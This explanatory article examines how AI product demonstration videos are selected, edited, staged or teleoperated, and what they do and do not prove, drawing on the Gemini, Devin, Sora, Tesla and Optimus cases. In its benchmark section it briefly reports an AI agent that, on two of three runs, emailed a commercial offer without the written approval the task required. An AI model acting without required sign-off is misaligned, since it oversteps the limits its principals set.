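# Selective demonstration videos in the marketing of AI products: how they are made, what they prove, and when they deceive

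## What is a demonstration video, and what do viewers take from it?

A demonstration video is a film that a company presents to the public as a record of its product doing something, so that viewers can judge for themselves. Makers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely heavily on these videos. A robotics company might post a minute of a machine loading a dishwasher, or a software company might post a screen recording of a program working through someone's email. The company may film one take, meaning a single attempt at the task, or a hundred. It chooses which takes to publish, how to cut them and what to say about human help. Publishing the successful or most impressive takes and withholding the rest is called cherry-picking, or selection.

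Technology demonstrations are much older than film. The sociologist Claude Rosental, in a chapter of Eckel, Ernst and Schröter's *Tech* (2023), a journal issue on technology demonstrations, defines a demo as a presentation of the working of a technology. Rosental's examples include the Atwood machine, a pulley with two weights that lecturers used in the eighteenth century to show the laws of motion, and the magic lantern in the nineteenth. Demos have always served other purposes besides proving that something works. At a large investment conference in Jerusalem in 2020, Rosental saw them connect start-ups with investors, associate politicians with technological progress and supply journalists with pictures. In their introduction to the issue, Eckel and colleagues add that huge numbers of demo images and videos now circulate online as "documents of proof" with no live presentation behind them.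 "Proof" overstates what a film can establish when its maker also sells the product, and how much a viewer may fairly conclude depends first on the type of film.

### Neighbouring forms

A dramatised advertisement uses actors and invented scenes to leave an impression. Viewers don't mistake a family enjoying breakfast for a test of the cereal. But if an acted scene includes five seconds of the real product apparently working, viewers will probably treat those five seconds as a demonstration.

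A concept video shows what a product might do one day, whether or not it can do so now. In *When a Product Is Still Fictional* (2016), Wong and Mulligan studied concept videos for two head-worn displays, Google Glass and Microsoft HoloLens. The 2012 Glass film follows a day in New York through the wearer's eyes and never shows the device. Google let a limited number of people buy early units a year later. Wong and Mulligan treat such films as a kind of fiction, showing one possible future out of many, but they also note that the companies mostly intend to sell the product in some form, and that "fictional" and "real" lie on a spectrum. This makes it easy to mistake a concept video for a demonstration. In his class slides *Making Robot Videos* (2023), Charles Kemp, a roboticist who was also technology chief and part-owner of a robot company, advised students to decide whether their film is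 conceptual, a demo or a product video, and to make that intention clear because it is easy to miscommunicate.

Filming a demonstration removes the risk of failure in front of an audience, because the engineer can use a successful run for the final film. The MIT Comm Lab, which coaches engineers in presenting their work, lists this among the advantages of video. It also gives more innocent reasons, that every viewer gets the same experience and that a film has room for experiments that would take too long to set up on stage. A live demonstration isn't a sample of ordinary use either. In *Demo or Die*, Wagner and Capucciati (1996) describe designing a demo for the software company SunSoft that was primarily a marketing tool rather than a product, with its own visual design and story. But a live audience knows that nobody picked the attempt after seeing how it ended. Public contests offer the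 same assurance. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), the writer Steve Newman advises readers to ignore demo videos but makes an exception for the World Humanoid Robot Games because they are harder to cherry-pick. The handful of clips Newman had watched from the games showed impressive feats and also many spectacular failures.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that counts failures as well as successes. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, tests each control program ten times on every real-world task. The testers restore the same starting layout of objects before each trial, so that all programs face the same arrangement, and end the trial if it reaches a step limit. For programs on the official leaderboard, they release all the evaluation videos along with the scores, and users can appeal against a score they think is wrong. Ten trials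 give only a rough success rate, but anyone who watches all the videos sees the failures too. This suggests that a marketing clip is weak evidence because it lacks this context, and hardly at all because it is a video.

In an independent test, someone with no stake in the sale picks the tasks, runs the product and reports the result. A benchmark score is not always independent, because a company can run a public benchmark on its own product and announce the result.

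### Three inferences from one clip

A viewer who watches a video of a robot folding a shirt may infer, at a minimum, that the robot folded that shirt at least once. Genuine footage is good evidence for that.

The viewer will probably also infer that the event happened as shown, at this speed, from these inputs and without a hidden helper. The footage is much weaker evidence for this, because it would not show a person just outside the frame. Evan Ackerman, who has watched tens of thousands of robot videos for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, warns in *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video* that it is not always clear, especially to non-roboticists, what a robot is doing on its own. Robohub's *Hizook on video ethics in robotics research* (2012) reported a call by the robotics blog Hizook for honesty about sped-up footage, motion capture and teleoperation, which is control of a robot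 by a person at a distance, often with a headset and hand controllers. Hizook was concerned that without disclosure the public would get a false picture of the state of the art, which would undermine support for research.

The most ambitious inference is that the same thing would happen for a buyer, with the buyer's own shirts, on an ordinary evening. A single clip cannot establish this, even when everything in it is exactly as it looks. In Science Friday's *What’s The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025), the journalist James Vincent cited the term "blind gymnast," from Nvidia's director of robotics, for a robot that can do a perfect backflip but cannot adapt to the room it is in. People make the inference anyway, and a humanoid shape may encourage it. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going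 viral on the Internet* (2026) that a robot arm doing a dance move may simply seem cool, while a humanoid doing the same move invites more misleading assumptions. This is an engineer's observation, and Hurst's company competes in this market, but it fits the way people judge one another, since we expect a person who dances well to be able to cross a cluttered room.

Most disputes over demonstration videos are about how the event shown happened or what buyers were promised, and few are about whether it happened at all. The company usually has not put either the method or the promise into words. Advertising law covers unstated claims too, because a "representation" is any claim that an advertisement conveys, in words or pictures, openly or by implication. The legal question is, roughly, whether a representation would mislead reasonable customers on a point that matters to them.

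Four bodies come up repeatedly in these disputes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US consumer protection agency, and its power over deceptive advertising covers AI products. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US securities regulator. It becomes involved when a company misleads investors, including by AI washing, which means making false or exaggerated claims about a product's use of AI or what its AI can do. The National Advertising Division (NAD) is the US advertising industry's voluntary self-regulatory body. According to *Advertising Counseling, Substantiation, and Disputes 101*, a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick, competitors bring most NAD challenges, and an advertiser who ignores a decision risks referral to the FTC. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is the UK's advertising regulator.

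The American bodies pay close attention to what a demonstration promises the buyer. The FTC tells advertisers in a 2024 guide that "Demonstrations must show how the product will perform under normal use." In *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*, the advertising lawyer Gonzalo Mon similarly concludes from NAD's decisions that a demonstration has to depict what ordinary consumers will experience.

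### How a clip departs from ordinary use

Six things can come between what the film shows and what a buyer would get.

- Selection: the company films many takes and publishes the good ones. The viewer might be seeing the one success in 100 attempts, as Newman puts it.
- Editing: the company changes genuine footage after filming, by cutting, speeding up, shortening waits or replacing sound. Ars Technica advises checking the playback speed of any robot video, because the machines are usually very slow.
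- Mock-up, or staging: a prop, a prepared set or a substitute input stands in for what the viewer believes is on the screen.
- Human help: a person steers the machine, steps in when it gets stuck, or does part of the task off camera. An autonomy label is a statement in or beside the video saying whether the machine acted without a human operator.
- A prepared setting: everything in the scene is real, but the company has arranged the objects, the lighting or the questions so that the hard parts of the task never come up.
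- An unreleased version: the company films a prototype, or a more powerful model than the one it sells.

Editing, mock-ups and human help mostly undermine what viewers infer about how the machine did the task. Selection, prepared settings and unreleased versions can leave that inference sound, because the machine really did the task at that speed and without help. These practices instead undermine what viewers infer about the results a buyer would get. They are also harder to detect from the film itself. A careful viewer may notice a jump in the picture or a clock running too fast, but the film shows no sign of the takes the company left out.

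Being on the list does not make any of the six wrong. Ackerman tells researchers that a good video selectively highlights the most interesting parts of the work and lasts one to three minutes. This is sensible advice, since hardly anyone would watch every take. The same guide recommends ending with about fifteen seconds of failures and stating clearly, on the video itself, any assistance the robot had.

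### Capability and reliability

Selection matters so much because a product that can do a task may not do it dependably. One honest take shows capability, meaning that the product can do the task at least once under the conditions filmed. It gives almost no evidence of reliability, which is how often the product succeeds in ordinary conditions.

Current AI systems can be much better at completing a task once than at completing it reliably. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tested AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) on 100 tasks in a simulated office workday, with three runs at each task. The best agent, Astra 6.2, solved 84.0% of the tasks in at least one run but only 50.0% in all three. On about a third of the tasks, it succeeded on some runs and failed on others. In one task, the agent played a television programming director dealing with an advertiser after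 a network broadcast displaced a local show. It could not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agreed in writing. The agent did everything right on one run, but on the other two it emailed the offer without approval, and on one of those it then tried to take the offer back. A recording of the successful run would have been genuine, but a customer watching it would not have known about the other two.

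Those percentages are not a general failure rate for office work, because the benchmark is hard by design. Barres and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of four leading models had failed it during development, and a run passes only if the agent meets every check. The useful comparison is between the share of tasks an agent completes at least once and the share it completes every time.

Robots show a similar gap between what they can do and what they do reliably. Many learned control programs involve chance, so the same robot facing the same objects may move differently each time. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) includes an experiment with Diffusion Policy, a common method for training robots from recorded examples. Drawing several candidate sequences of movements and keeping the best one raised the success rate from 31% to 48%, with large gains from five candidates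 or fewer. The program could often produce a successful sequence, but not reliably on a single try. A film crew that keeps the best take makes a comparable selection by hand, while the buyer gets the result of a single try.

Researchers define reliability in different ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, uses the word only for consistent performance over time and across repetitions, and uses robustness for success when conditions change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition drawn from aviation and nuclear engineering, with four components: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). One of their measures of consistency scores each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts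 that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

For someone deciding whether to buy a machine, these refinements mostly come down to how often it will work at home. Homes differ from the studio and from one another, so a success rate in ordinary conditions already reflects some of what engineers call robustness.

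For example, a hypothetical company sells a home robot built to clear the table after a meal. In ordinary conditions, the robot succeeds in 1 attempt out of 20 on average. The company films 50 attempts in those conditions and publishes one successful take. The video is uncut and plays at normal speed, nobody steers or helps the robot, and the robot shown is the model on sale. The company doesn't say how many takes it made to get the published one, and most real companies don't either.

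## How have demonstrations of AI software been made?

The company in that example only had to choose a take. Makers of software videos can adjust much more, because viewers cannot tell from the screen how a question reached the program, how long the program took to answer or how many other answers it gave. The best-documented case is a video that Google released on 6 December 2023 to introduce its Gemini model. Much of what outsiders know about how it was made comes from Google's own account.

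### The Gemini film

Gemini is a family of "multimodal" AI models, which take in pictures as well as text. In the film *Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI*, a person draws, gestures and moves objects on a table while asking questions aloud, and a voice answers almost at once. The voice comments on a squiggle as it becomes a drawing of a duck, then says "What the quack!" when shown a blue toy duck. It names a game from hand gestures, follows a ball of paper under shuffled cups and corrects the order of sketches of the Sun, Saturn and the Earth. The film had a million views within about a day, according to the technology site TechCrunch.

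The conversation shown in the film never took place. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, reported that Google had filmed the footage first and prompted the model afterwards, "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The trade magazine Assembly reported that the researchers then edited together the successful responses. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that the speaker's lines came from the typed prompts. Olson (2023) called the film "a feat in spin" in a column for the newspaper *Mint*, *Google's Gemini Is Impressive But OpenAI Still Leads This Race*.

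Google disclosed the method on the day of the launch, when *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on its developer blog, gave examples of the prompts. The table compares five scenes with what Google's staff did, based on the BBC's account for the toy duck and Chen's post for the other four.

| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | Hands make gestures in silence and Gemini names the game | Showed three stills together and typed "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." |
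| Sun, Saturn, Earth | The speaker asks only whether the order is correct | Also typed an instruction to consider the distance from the Sun |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows the ball as the cups move | Typed in where the ball started, gave two worked examples and showed stills of the swaps |
| Map game | Gemini invents a guessing game when the speaker asks for an idea | Typed in the rules and a sample round |
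| Toy duck | The speaker squeezes the duck, mentions the squeak, and Gemini names the material | Showed a still and typed that the duck squeaks |

Chen's examples show how much the hints made the hand gesture task easier. Given only a still of the fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It described the open hand as an open hand and read the two fingers as the number two. It identified rock, paper, scissors only when it was given all three pictures at once, with a hint that they belonged to a game. A program watching the gestures one after another, as Gemini appears to do in the film, might well have misread them.

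The cup trick took even more preparation. Chen wrote the ball's position in a simple notation, such as "empty, empty, ball", and worked through two swaps before asking Gemini to continue with a third. Gemini still had to recognise from the pictures which cups had moved, which is a real achievement, but Chen had already turned the puzzle into a pattern for it to extend. Chen admitted that the model sometimes gets this wrong and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confuses it. The post does not give a success rate or the number of attempts for any scene.

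In the film, Gemini's reply to the gestures opens with "I know what you're doing!", a phrase missing from the reply in Chen's post. Google said that it had shortened outputs, but that does not explain the extra phrase. Chen presents the post as a sample of the prompting approaches, not a complete log, so the film may have used a different run.

TechCrunch complained that Google had not said whether its Gemini video showed Gemini Pro, which people could already use, or the stronger Ultra, due the following year. According to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023), Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the duck-drawing demo was still at the research stage and not part of any Google product.

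### The captions, the defence and the NAD inquiry

Google's Gemini demo video included disclosures. DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) quotes an opening caption about testing the model by "showing it a series of images". Another note at the start reads "Sequences shortened throughout", according to the advertising lawyers at Kelley Drye. A fuller note was in the description below the video, behind the "more" button, where Google explained that it had reduced latency (the wait before the model answers) and shortened the outputs. A link beside that note led to Chen's post.

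Someone who read all the text on the video page but did not follow the link would still have misunderstood how the film was made. The note about shorter waits suggests a live exchange with the pauses trimmed, and the captions do not mention typing. The phrase "a series of images" is accurate, but it also describes any video, and few people would take it to mean a handful of stills with written hints. DailyAI's reviewers were so excited on first viewing that they missed the opening text.

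Google's executives defended the film. "The video is completely real," Sissie Hsiao, the vice-president in charge of the company's chatbot, told a conference on 11 December. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reports the rest of the defence, that the prompts and responses were real and that Google had shortened parts for brevity and disclosed this. This is a good answer to the charge that Google wrote Gemini's lines, but most critics accepted that Gemini had produced them. They objected to the speed and to the way the film showed the questions reaching Gemini.

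The second ground came from Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of the Gemini project, who wrote that the film "illustrates what the multimodal user experiences built with Gemini could look like". That describes a concept video, but the title called it a hands-on, and a hands-on with a phone should show how the phone actually works, as Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* points out. According to TechCrunch, no one would have minded if the film had opened with "This is a stylized representation of interactions our researchers tested."

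TechCrunch called the film "faked" in its headline, and a Google spokesperson asked it to change the word. The Decoder's word, "staged", seems more accurate. Vinyals posted a clip of the developer tools in which Gemini answered the planets question without the hint about the Sun, although the prompt told it that it was an expert on planets. So Gemini could do a good part of what the film showed if someone typed the question and supplied the pictures. Still, The Decoder, citing Bloomberg and The Information, reports that jokes circulated inside Google and that one employee complained the film gave an unrealistic picture of how easily people could get impressive results.

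The NAD then opened an inquiry as part of its routine monitoring. It asked whether the film accurately showed how, and how quickly, Gemini responded to voice and video prompts. BBB National Programs, the NAD's parent organisation, announced the outcome on 12 September in *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). Google agreed to unlist the standalone film, which removed it from search results, and not to post it on other channels. The film stayed available alongside the blog post that explains how Google made it.

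The NAD did not review the claims on their merits, so the case did not settle whether the film was misleading. For compliance purposes, the NAD treats the claims as though it had recommended that Google drop them, which matters if Google makes them again. According to Kelley Drye's lawyers, the NAD was not concerned that people would be misled if they saw the film together with the blog post. The same footage was therefore acceptable with a full explanation next to it. That explanation had existed since the first day, and the only change was where people would find it. By then nine months had passed, and the film had already reached most of its audience.

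The lawyers expected the NAD to keep watching AI demonstrations, and the following year it reviewed Apple's advertisements for Siri. Google, meanwhile, had built a research prototype, Project Astra, that came closer to what the film depicted. A staff writer who tried it reported in Google's *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates* that it could understand speech and a live video feed at the same time. Google also began to label some of its films as single takes.

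### Choosing the task and the prompt

A company can shape a demonstration by choosing which tasks to give the program. On 12 March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an agent that plans and writes code by itself. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) includes videos of it working on seven tasks, the last of which came from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Wu, the company's chief executive, wrote that the team had tried giving Devin real Upwork jobs "and it could do those too!"

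The following month Carl Brown, a veteran programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the Upwork film step by step. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* sets out the main objections. The client had a repository (a shared folder of code) containing computer-vision models and wanted written instructions for running them on a server rented from Amazon. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the job post, which said that the client wanted to run the models, and told it to figure out the rest. This left out the request for instructions. Devin ran a model and compiled a report, neither of which the client had asked for.

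The film also shows Devin finding and fixing a bug. Brown noticed that the faulty file was not in the client's repository, because Devin had created it. A viewer who did not check the repository would think the agent could repair other people's code, when it had fixed its own. The edited film also gives no sense of how long the work took. 80 Level reports that Devin needed many hours, while Brown did what the client had really asked for in about half an hour. Speed matters less than Brown's comparison suggests, since an agent can work overnight and cost less than a programmer.

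Devansh, a machine-learning engineer, spotted the words "road damage" in the on-screen search box and concluded that Cognition had looked for a suitable job. 80 Level reasonably considered this normal for promotional material. Leaving out the part of the job that defines success is more serious, because viewers see a completed task and cannot tell that it was the wrong one. The claim attached to the video made the problem worse. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* gives the video's title as "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle" and describes it as essentially a claim that Devin could make money from Upwork jobs, but the footage did not show a client accepting the work.

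Wu's launch post included test results that were a much better guide to the product than the films. Cognition had tested Devin on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and Devin solved 13.86% of them without help. This was far above the previous best of 1.96%, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven. One of the films on the same page shows Devin solving a SWE-bench problem, a bug in a Python algebra program, and readers could learn from the results a few lines below that such successes were unusual.

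Independent testing gave similar results. Tangermann reports in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* that data scientists at Answer.AI, a research lab, tested Devin on 20 tasks over a month. It failed at 14, succeeded at three and gave inconclusive results on three. TweakTown's "85%" counts the inconclusive results as failures. Three successes out of 20 is 15%, close to Cognition's own benchmark figure, although the tasks were different and the sample was small. None of these results describe the present product. In a 2026 interview summarised by AI Directory, Wu said that Devin was writing much of Cognition's own code.

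### Sampling, correction and post-production

Programs that generate text or video can give different results from one run to the next, as robots do, so the maker of a film can repeat a prompt until the result is good. OpenAI's Sora, which turns written descriptions into video, is a clear example because the makers of one well-known Sora film talked openly about their work.

When OpenAI introduced Sora in February 2024, it stated on the launch page that Sora had generated all the videos there directly, without retouching. The statement did not cover how OpenAI had chosen them. A second page, OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), followed on 25 March with films by artists who had early access. One was "Air Head", a film of about a minute and a half by the Toronto production company Shy Kids, about a man with a yellow balloon for a head.

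In fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, said that the team generated hundreds of clips of 10 to 20 seconds each, and guessed that the ratio of generated to finished footage was 300 to 1. For a 90-second film, that ratio means seven and a half hours of footage, or 1,350 to 2,700 clips, which is more than "hundreds" suggests. Cederberg warned that "my math is bad". Even with only a few hundred clips, the team would have discarded nearly everything Sora produced.

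Much of the waste came from a lack of control. Cederberg estimated that asking for a camera pan produced one about six times in ten. If a shot depended on two such instructions, and they succeeded independently, both would work about 36% of the time. The balloon was not always yellow, and sometimes it had a face. Cederberg compared prompting for the timing of an action to playing a slot machine. DIYPhotography's *Sora AI isn’t a ‘magic trick’* reports that the director, Walter Woodman, used the same comparison in a behind-the-scenes film that Shy Kids released.

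The team then corrected by hand the errors that sampling had not fixed. They removed faces from the balloon and recoloured it. Futurism (2024) describes a scene where the man chases his head through a park, in which Sora had made the balloon red and given the body a second, mannequin-like head. Many clips looked like slow motion, so the team sped them up. When they wanted the camera to tilt from the man's jeans up to the balloon, Sora kept the balloon in view throughout, so they generated a tall image and moved a cropped frame up it. They also worked at low resolution to save time and enlarged the result with other AI software, then added film grain and flicker so that the shots matched. Cederberg supplied the voice.

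All of this is normal in film-making, and Sora generated all the source footage. Three people made the whole film in about two weeks. TechRadar argued that the revelations were no reason to think less of Sora. That is a fair view of "Air Head" as a short film, and Shy Kids had been candid about how they made it. But OpenAI also used the film to introduce a product that the public could not yet try. Viewers learned little about what Sora would produce from a typed description, because three professionals had selected, repainted and retimed the footage.

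It is unclear whether OpenAI warned viewers. OpenAI states on its page that the artists edited the videos and were free to modify what Sora generated, but Futurism wrote in April 2024 that OpenAI had presented "Air Head" without any disclaimer about extra editing. Either Futurism overlooked the statement or OpenAI added it later. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December 2024. Ordinary users could not compare their own results with the film until then.

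Software can also choose among outputs automatically, by a rule that the maker can describe. When Google launched Gemini, the model's headline score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, came from a method called CoT@32, in which the model works through each question 32 times and, if enough of the answers agree, gives the most common one. Google compared this with a score that OpenAI's GPT-4 had obtained by a simpler method. The Decoder points out that Gemini Ultra scored 2.7% below GPT-4 when both used the simpler one. Taking a majority vote is a legitimate way to improve a program, and a customer could do the same at greater cost, but Google's comparison gave only Gemini the benefit of it. A person who picks the best of many clips has an advantage over any voting rule, because the person already knows what a good result looks like.

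### Why companies record

A live demonstration is riskier for AI programs than for most software, because a prompt that worked in rehearsal may fail on stage. Recording removes this risk. Live demonstrations can also fail for other reasons. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg presented Meta's new smart glasses live at the company's annual conference. The built-in assistant skipped ahead in a recipe that a cook was asking it to explain, and later Zuckerberg could not answer a video call on the glasses. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, explained on Instagram that the cook's command had started the assistant on many other glasses in the building and overloaded a server, and that a software bug had blocked the call. Neither explanation concerned the quality of the AI, but the audience saw the product fail. For a recorded video, the crew could have filmed both scenes again.

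Google's chatbot Bard, a predecessor of Gemini, is a common example of a failed demonstration. Its most famous mistake appeared in a promotional clip rather than a live demonstration. In the clip, which Google published in February 2023, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers noticed, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost around $100 billion in market value in a day. Fortune (2023) described the demo as "demoralizing" and reported that employees questioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at a staff meeting the next month.

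Recording a demonstration lets a company check the AI's answers before anyone sees them, but only if someone does so. Google made a similar mistake two years later in 50 Super Bowl advertisements, one for each US state, showing how small businesses used its AI. The one about a Wisconsin cheese shop included the false statistic that Gouda made up most of the cheese eaten worldwide. Fortune (2025) reports that Google corrected it. A company can correct a recording, but an audience that has seen a live mistake remembers it.

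Commercial timing adds to the pressure. ChatGPT had surprised Google a year before the Gemini film, and TheWrap's *Google’s Gemini Marketing Trick* suggests that the need to deliver something revolutionary led the marketing to lose touch with reality. Cognition released its film just as it announced $21 million in funding, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* asked whether it was a marketing stunt. The timing is documented, but these interpretations of the companies' motives come from outsiders.

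A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company made the Gemini film "to showcase the range of Gemini's capabilities and to inspire developers", and Hsiao cited brevity. Google's stated reasons do not include fear of failure. They are sensible reasons for making a short film with many scenes, since a live session with the same range would have been slow to watch, but they do not explain why a voice replaced the typed prompts. Developers hoping to build with Gemini would have found the prompts more useful than the voice. Chen's post prints them and ends by inviting readers to try their own.

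## What can a robot or self-driving video leave out?

Anyone who doubted the Gemini film could try Chen's prompts. But hardly anyone who watches a film of a humanoid robot has one to test, so viewers mostly have to rely on the film and the company's description of it.

A video can also leave out what is controlling the machine. NeuroLogica Blog's *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025) gives three possibilities: the robot may sense its surroundings and choose its own movements, it may repeat a sequence that someone programmed in advance, or a person may be steering it. All three can look the same on film.

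### What viewers can check

A hidden operator can control a robot's whole body, not just an arm. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) describes TWIST, a system built in 2025 by researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University, in which a humanoid copies a person's full-body posture. Fluid, natural movement is therefore no evidence that a robot is acting alone. Sometimes the footage reveals the operator, for example when someone at the edge of the frame is holding a controller. If the operator is in another room, outsiders have only the company's word. Dipam Patel, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that people should take a demonstration with "a very big pinch of salt" unless the company explicitly calls it completely autonomous. That is a sensible default, but it will sometimes be unfair, because some makers don't say whether their robots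 are acting autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) found no autonomy label on five of ten makers' videos, and notes that Unitree labels some of its posts "Fully Autonomous" and leaves others unlabelled.

Playback speed is easier to check, because objects fall at a known rate. Something dropped from one metre takes about 0.45 seconds to land, which is 13 or 14 frames at 30 frames a second. If the company has sped the film up four times, it lands in three or four frames. Pouring water or a person walking past gives a similar clue. Without such a clue, a viewer cannot tell how fast a robot is moving rigid objects around a table. Sped-up film can hide a large difference in speed. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 simple manual tasks, such as opening doors and peeling an orange, as a challenge to robot makers. The start-up Physical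 Intelligence demonstrated ten of them about three and a half months later. According to Understanding AI, its robot took four to ten times as long as a human on almost all of them. A film sped up by the same factor would show the robot working at a human pace.

The company may also have rehearsed in the place where it filmed. A change in the lighting could make many past robot demonstrations fail. Viewers can check whether a company's films all use the same kitchen and whether anyone rearranges the objects, but not whether the machine has practised there or holds a detailed map of the place. A demonstration somewhere new is more convincing. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, the start-up Generalist showed two robot arms putting a phone into its box and taking it out again. Generalist said that it had only a handful of days to prepare and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall,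 though visitors had to take its word about the training. Several roboticists told Understanding AI that this was the most impressive demonstration they saw at the conference.

A robot can also learn one routine well without gaining a general skill. Physical Intelligence's staff taught their robot to turn a sock inside out by steering it through the task and training it on 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. Across the tasks it still succeeded only 52% of the time. A film of one success would show neither the training nor the failures. Viewers can look for variation, such as a different sock, a new starting position or someone interfering halfway through. Without it, they cannot tell a general skill from a memorised routine. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, gave the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given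 one with buckles. A warehouse robot made by the Chinese company Galbot needed training on every new item added to the shelves, although the company said this took only five minutes.

Editors can cut out the moments when a robot drops something and tries again, or when a person steps in. In NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, points out that in a Tesla film of its Optimus humanoid, only a slow walk on flat ground lasted more than a few seconds, and every other shot changed after two or three. To a roboticist, the lack of an uncut shot of a whole task usually suggests that the robot does the task badly, and scientific papers in the field require uncut footage. Frequent cuts are only a hint, since advertisements also use them for style.

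Cuts can also hide that a robot does only part of a chore. Crowe wrote in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (November 2025) that nobody had shown a humanoid doing the laundry from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away. Viewers who know the chore can notice a missing step, but even an uncut video doesn't show whether a person stepped in during other, unreleased runs. The robot maker Figure counts a test run as a failure if someone has to intervene for safety, but viewers can't apply that rule to runs they never see.

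### Tesla's 2016 self-driving film

In October 2016 Tesla released a film of a Model X driving on public roads with a person behind the wheel. According to the opening caption, the car was driving itself and the person, who was "only there for legal reasons," was not doing anything. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the film on Twitter, writing that the car drove through city streets and along a highway and then found a parking spot with "no human input at all."

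In 2021 *The New York Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that Tesla's engineers had mapped the route in advance and that a car had crashed during attempts to complete the shoot. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, confirmed this in sworn pretrial testimony in July 2022. Reuters found the transcript and reported on it in January 2023, in an article KSL republished as *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*.

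Elluswamy testified that the Autopilot team made the film at Musk's request. The car used 3D mapping on a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's then headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking with nobody in the driver's seat, it hit a fence in Tesla's car park. The lawyer asked whether the film showed how Autopilot performed in the cars Tesla was selling, and Elluswamy answered "It does not." Elluswamy said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system".

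The caption addressed what most viewers would ask, whether the person in the seat was driving. It may have been literally true, because the interventions Elluswamy described took place in test runs, not necessarily in the published take. But Tesla left out the map, the failed runs and the fact that customers could not buy this version of the software. Viewers could not have worked out any of this from the footage. Owners could have discovered that their own cars lacked these abilities, but only by trying them on a public road.

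Elluswamy in effect described this as a concept video, much as Vinyals later described the Gemini film. The Drive points out that Musk had reportedly told staff to expect publicity about the car's potential, not its existing abilities, yet the caption is in the present tense. It should have made clear that the video was about the future.

Elluswamy gave this testimony in a lawsuit brought by the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when a Tesla running on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California. The family's lawyer, Andrew McDevitt, called it "obviously misleading to feature that video without any disclaimer or asterisk". Tesla pointed out that it warned drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stated on its website that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". In 2020, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Huang's distraction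 and Autopilot's limitations had probably caused the crash, and that Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers had contributed. Fortune (2023) reported that phone data suggested Huang might have been playing a game. Tesla settled the case in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury decided whether the film had misled anyone.

The film also came up in a Florida case over the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Tesla hit a truck in 2019 while on Autopilot. In November 2023 the trial judge, Reid Scott, allowed the family to seek punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant. Scott relied partly on the film, because nothing in it indicated that it was aspirational or that the technology was not yet on the market. A state appeals court reversed his decision in February 2025. Neither ruling followed a trial on whether the film was deceptive.

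### Optimus and other robots at live events

Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and mingled with guests at the company's "We, Robot" party in October 2024. Musk told the audience, "Optimus is not a canned video," and promised that the robots would walk among them. He said that the robot would eventually do "whatever you can think of," including babysitting, mowing the lawn and fetching groceries.

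Bloomberg then reported that Tesla employees had remotely overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests. Gene Munster, an investor who attended, admitted he had been "fooled". Milan Kovac, the head of the Optimus programme, acknowledged that people had assisted the robots "to some extent". Munster's experience suggests that attending a demonstration in person offers little protection against a hidden operator, although Musk's remark about canned video was true and a live audience does know that nobody picked the best take.

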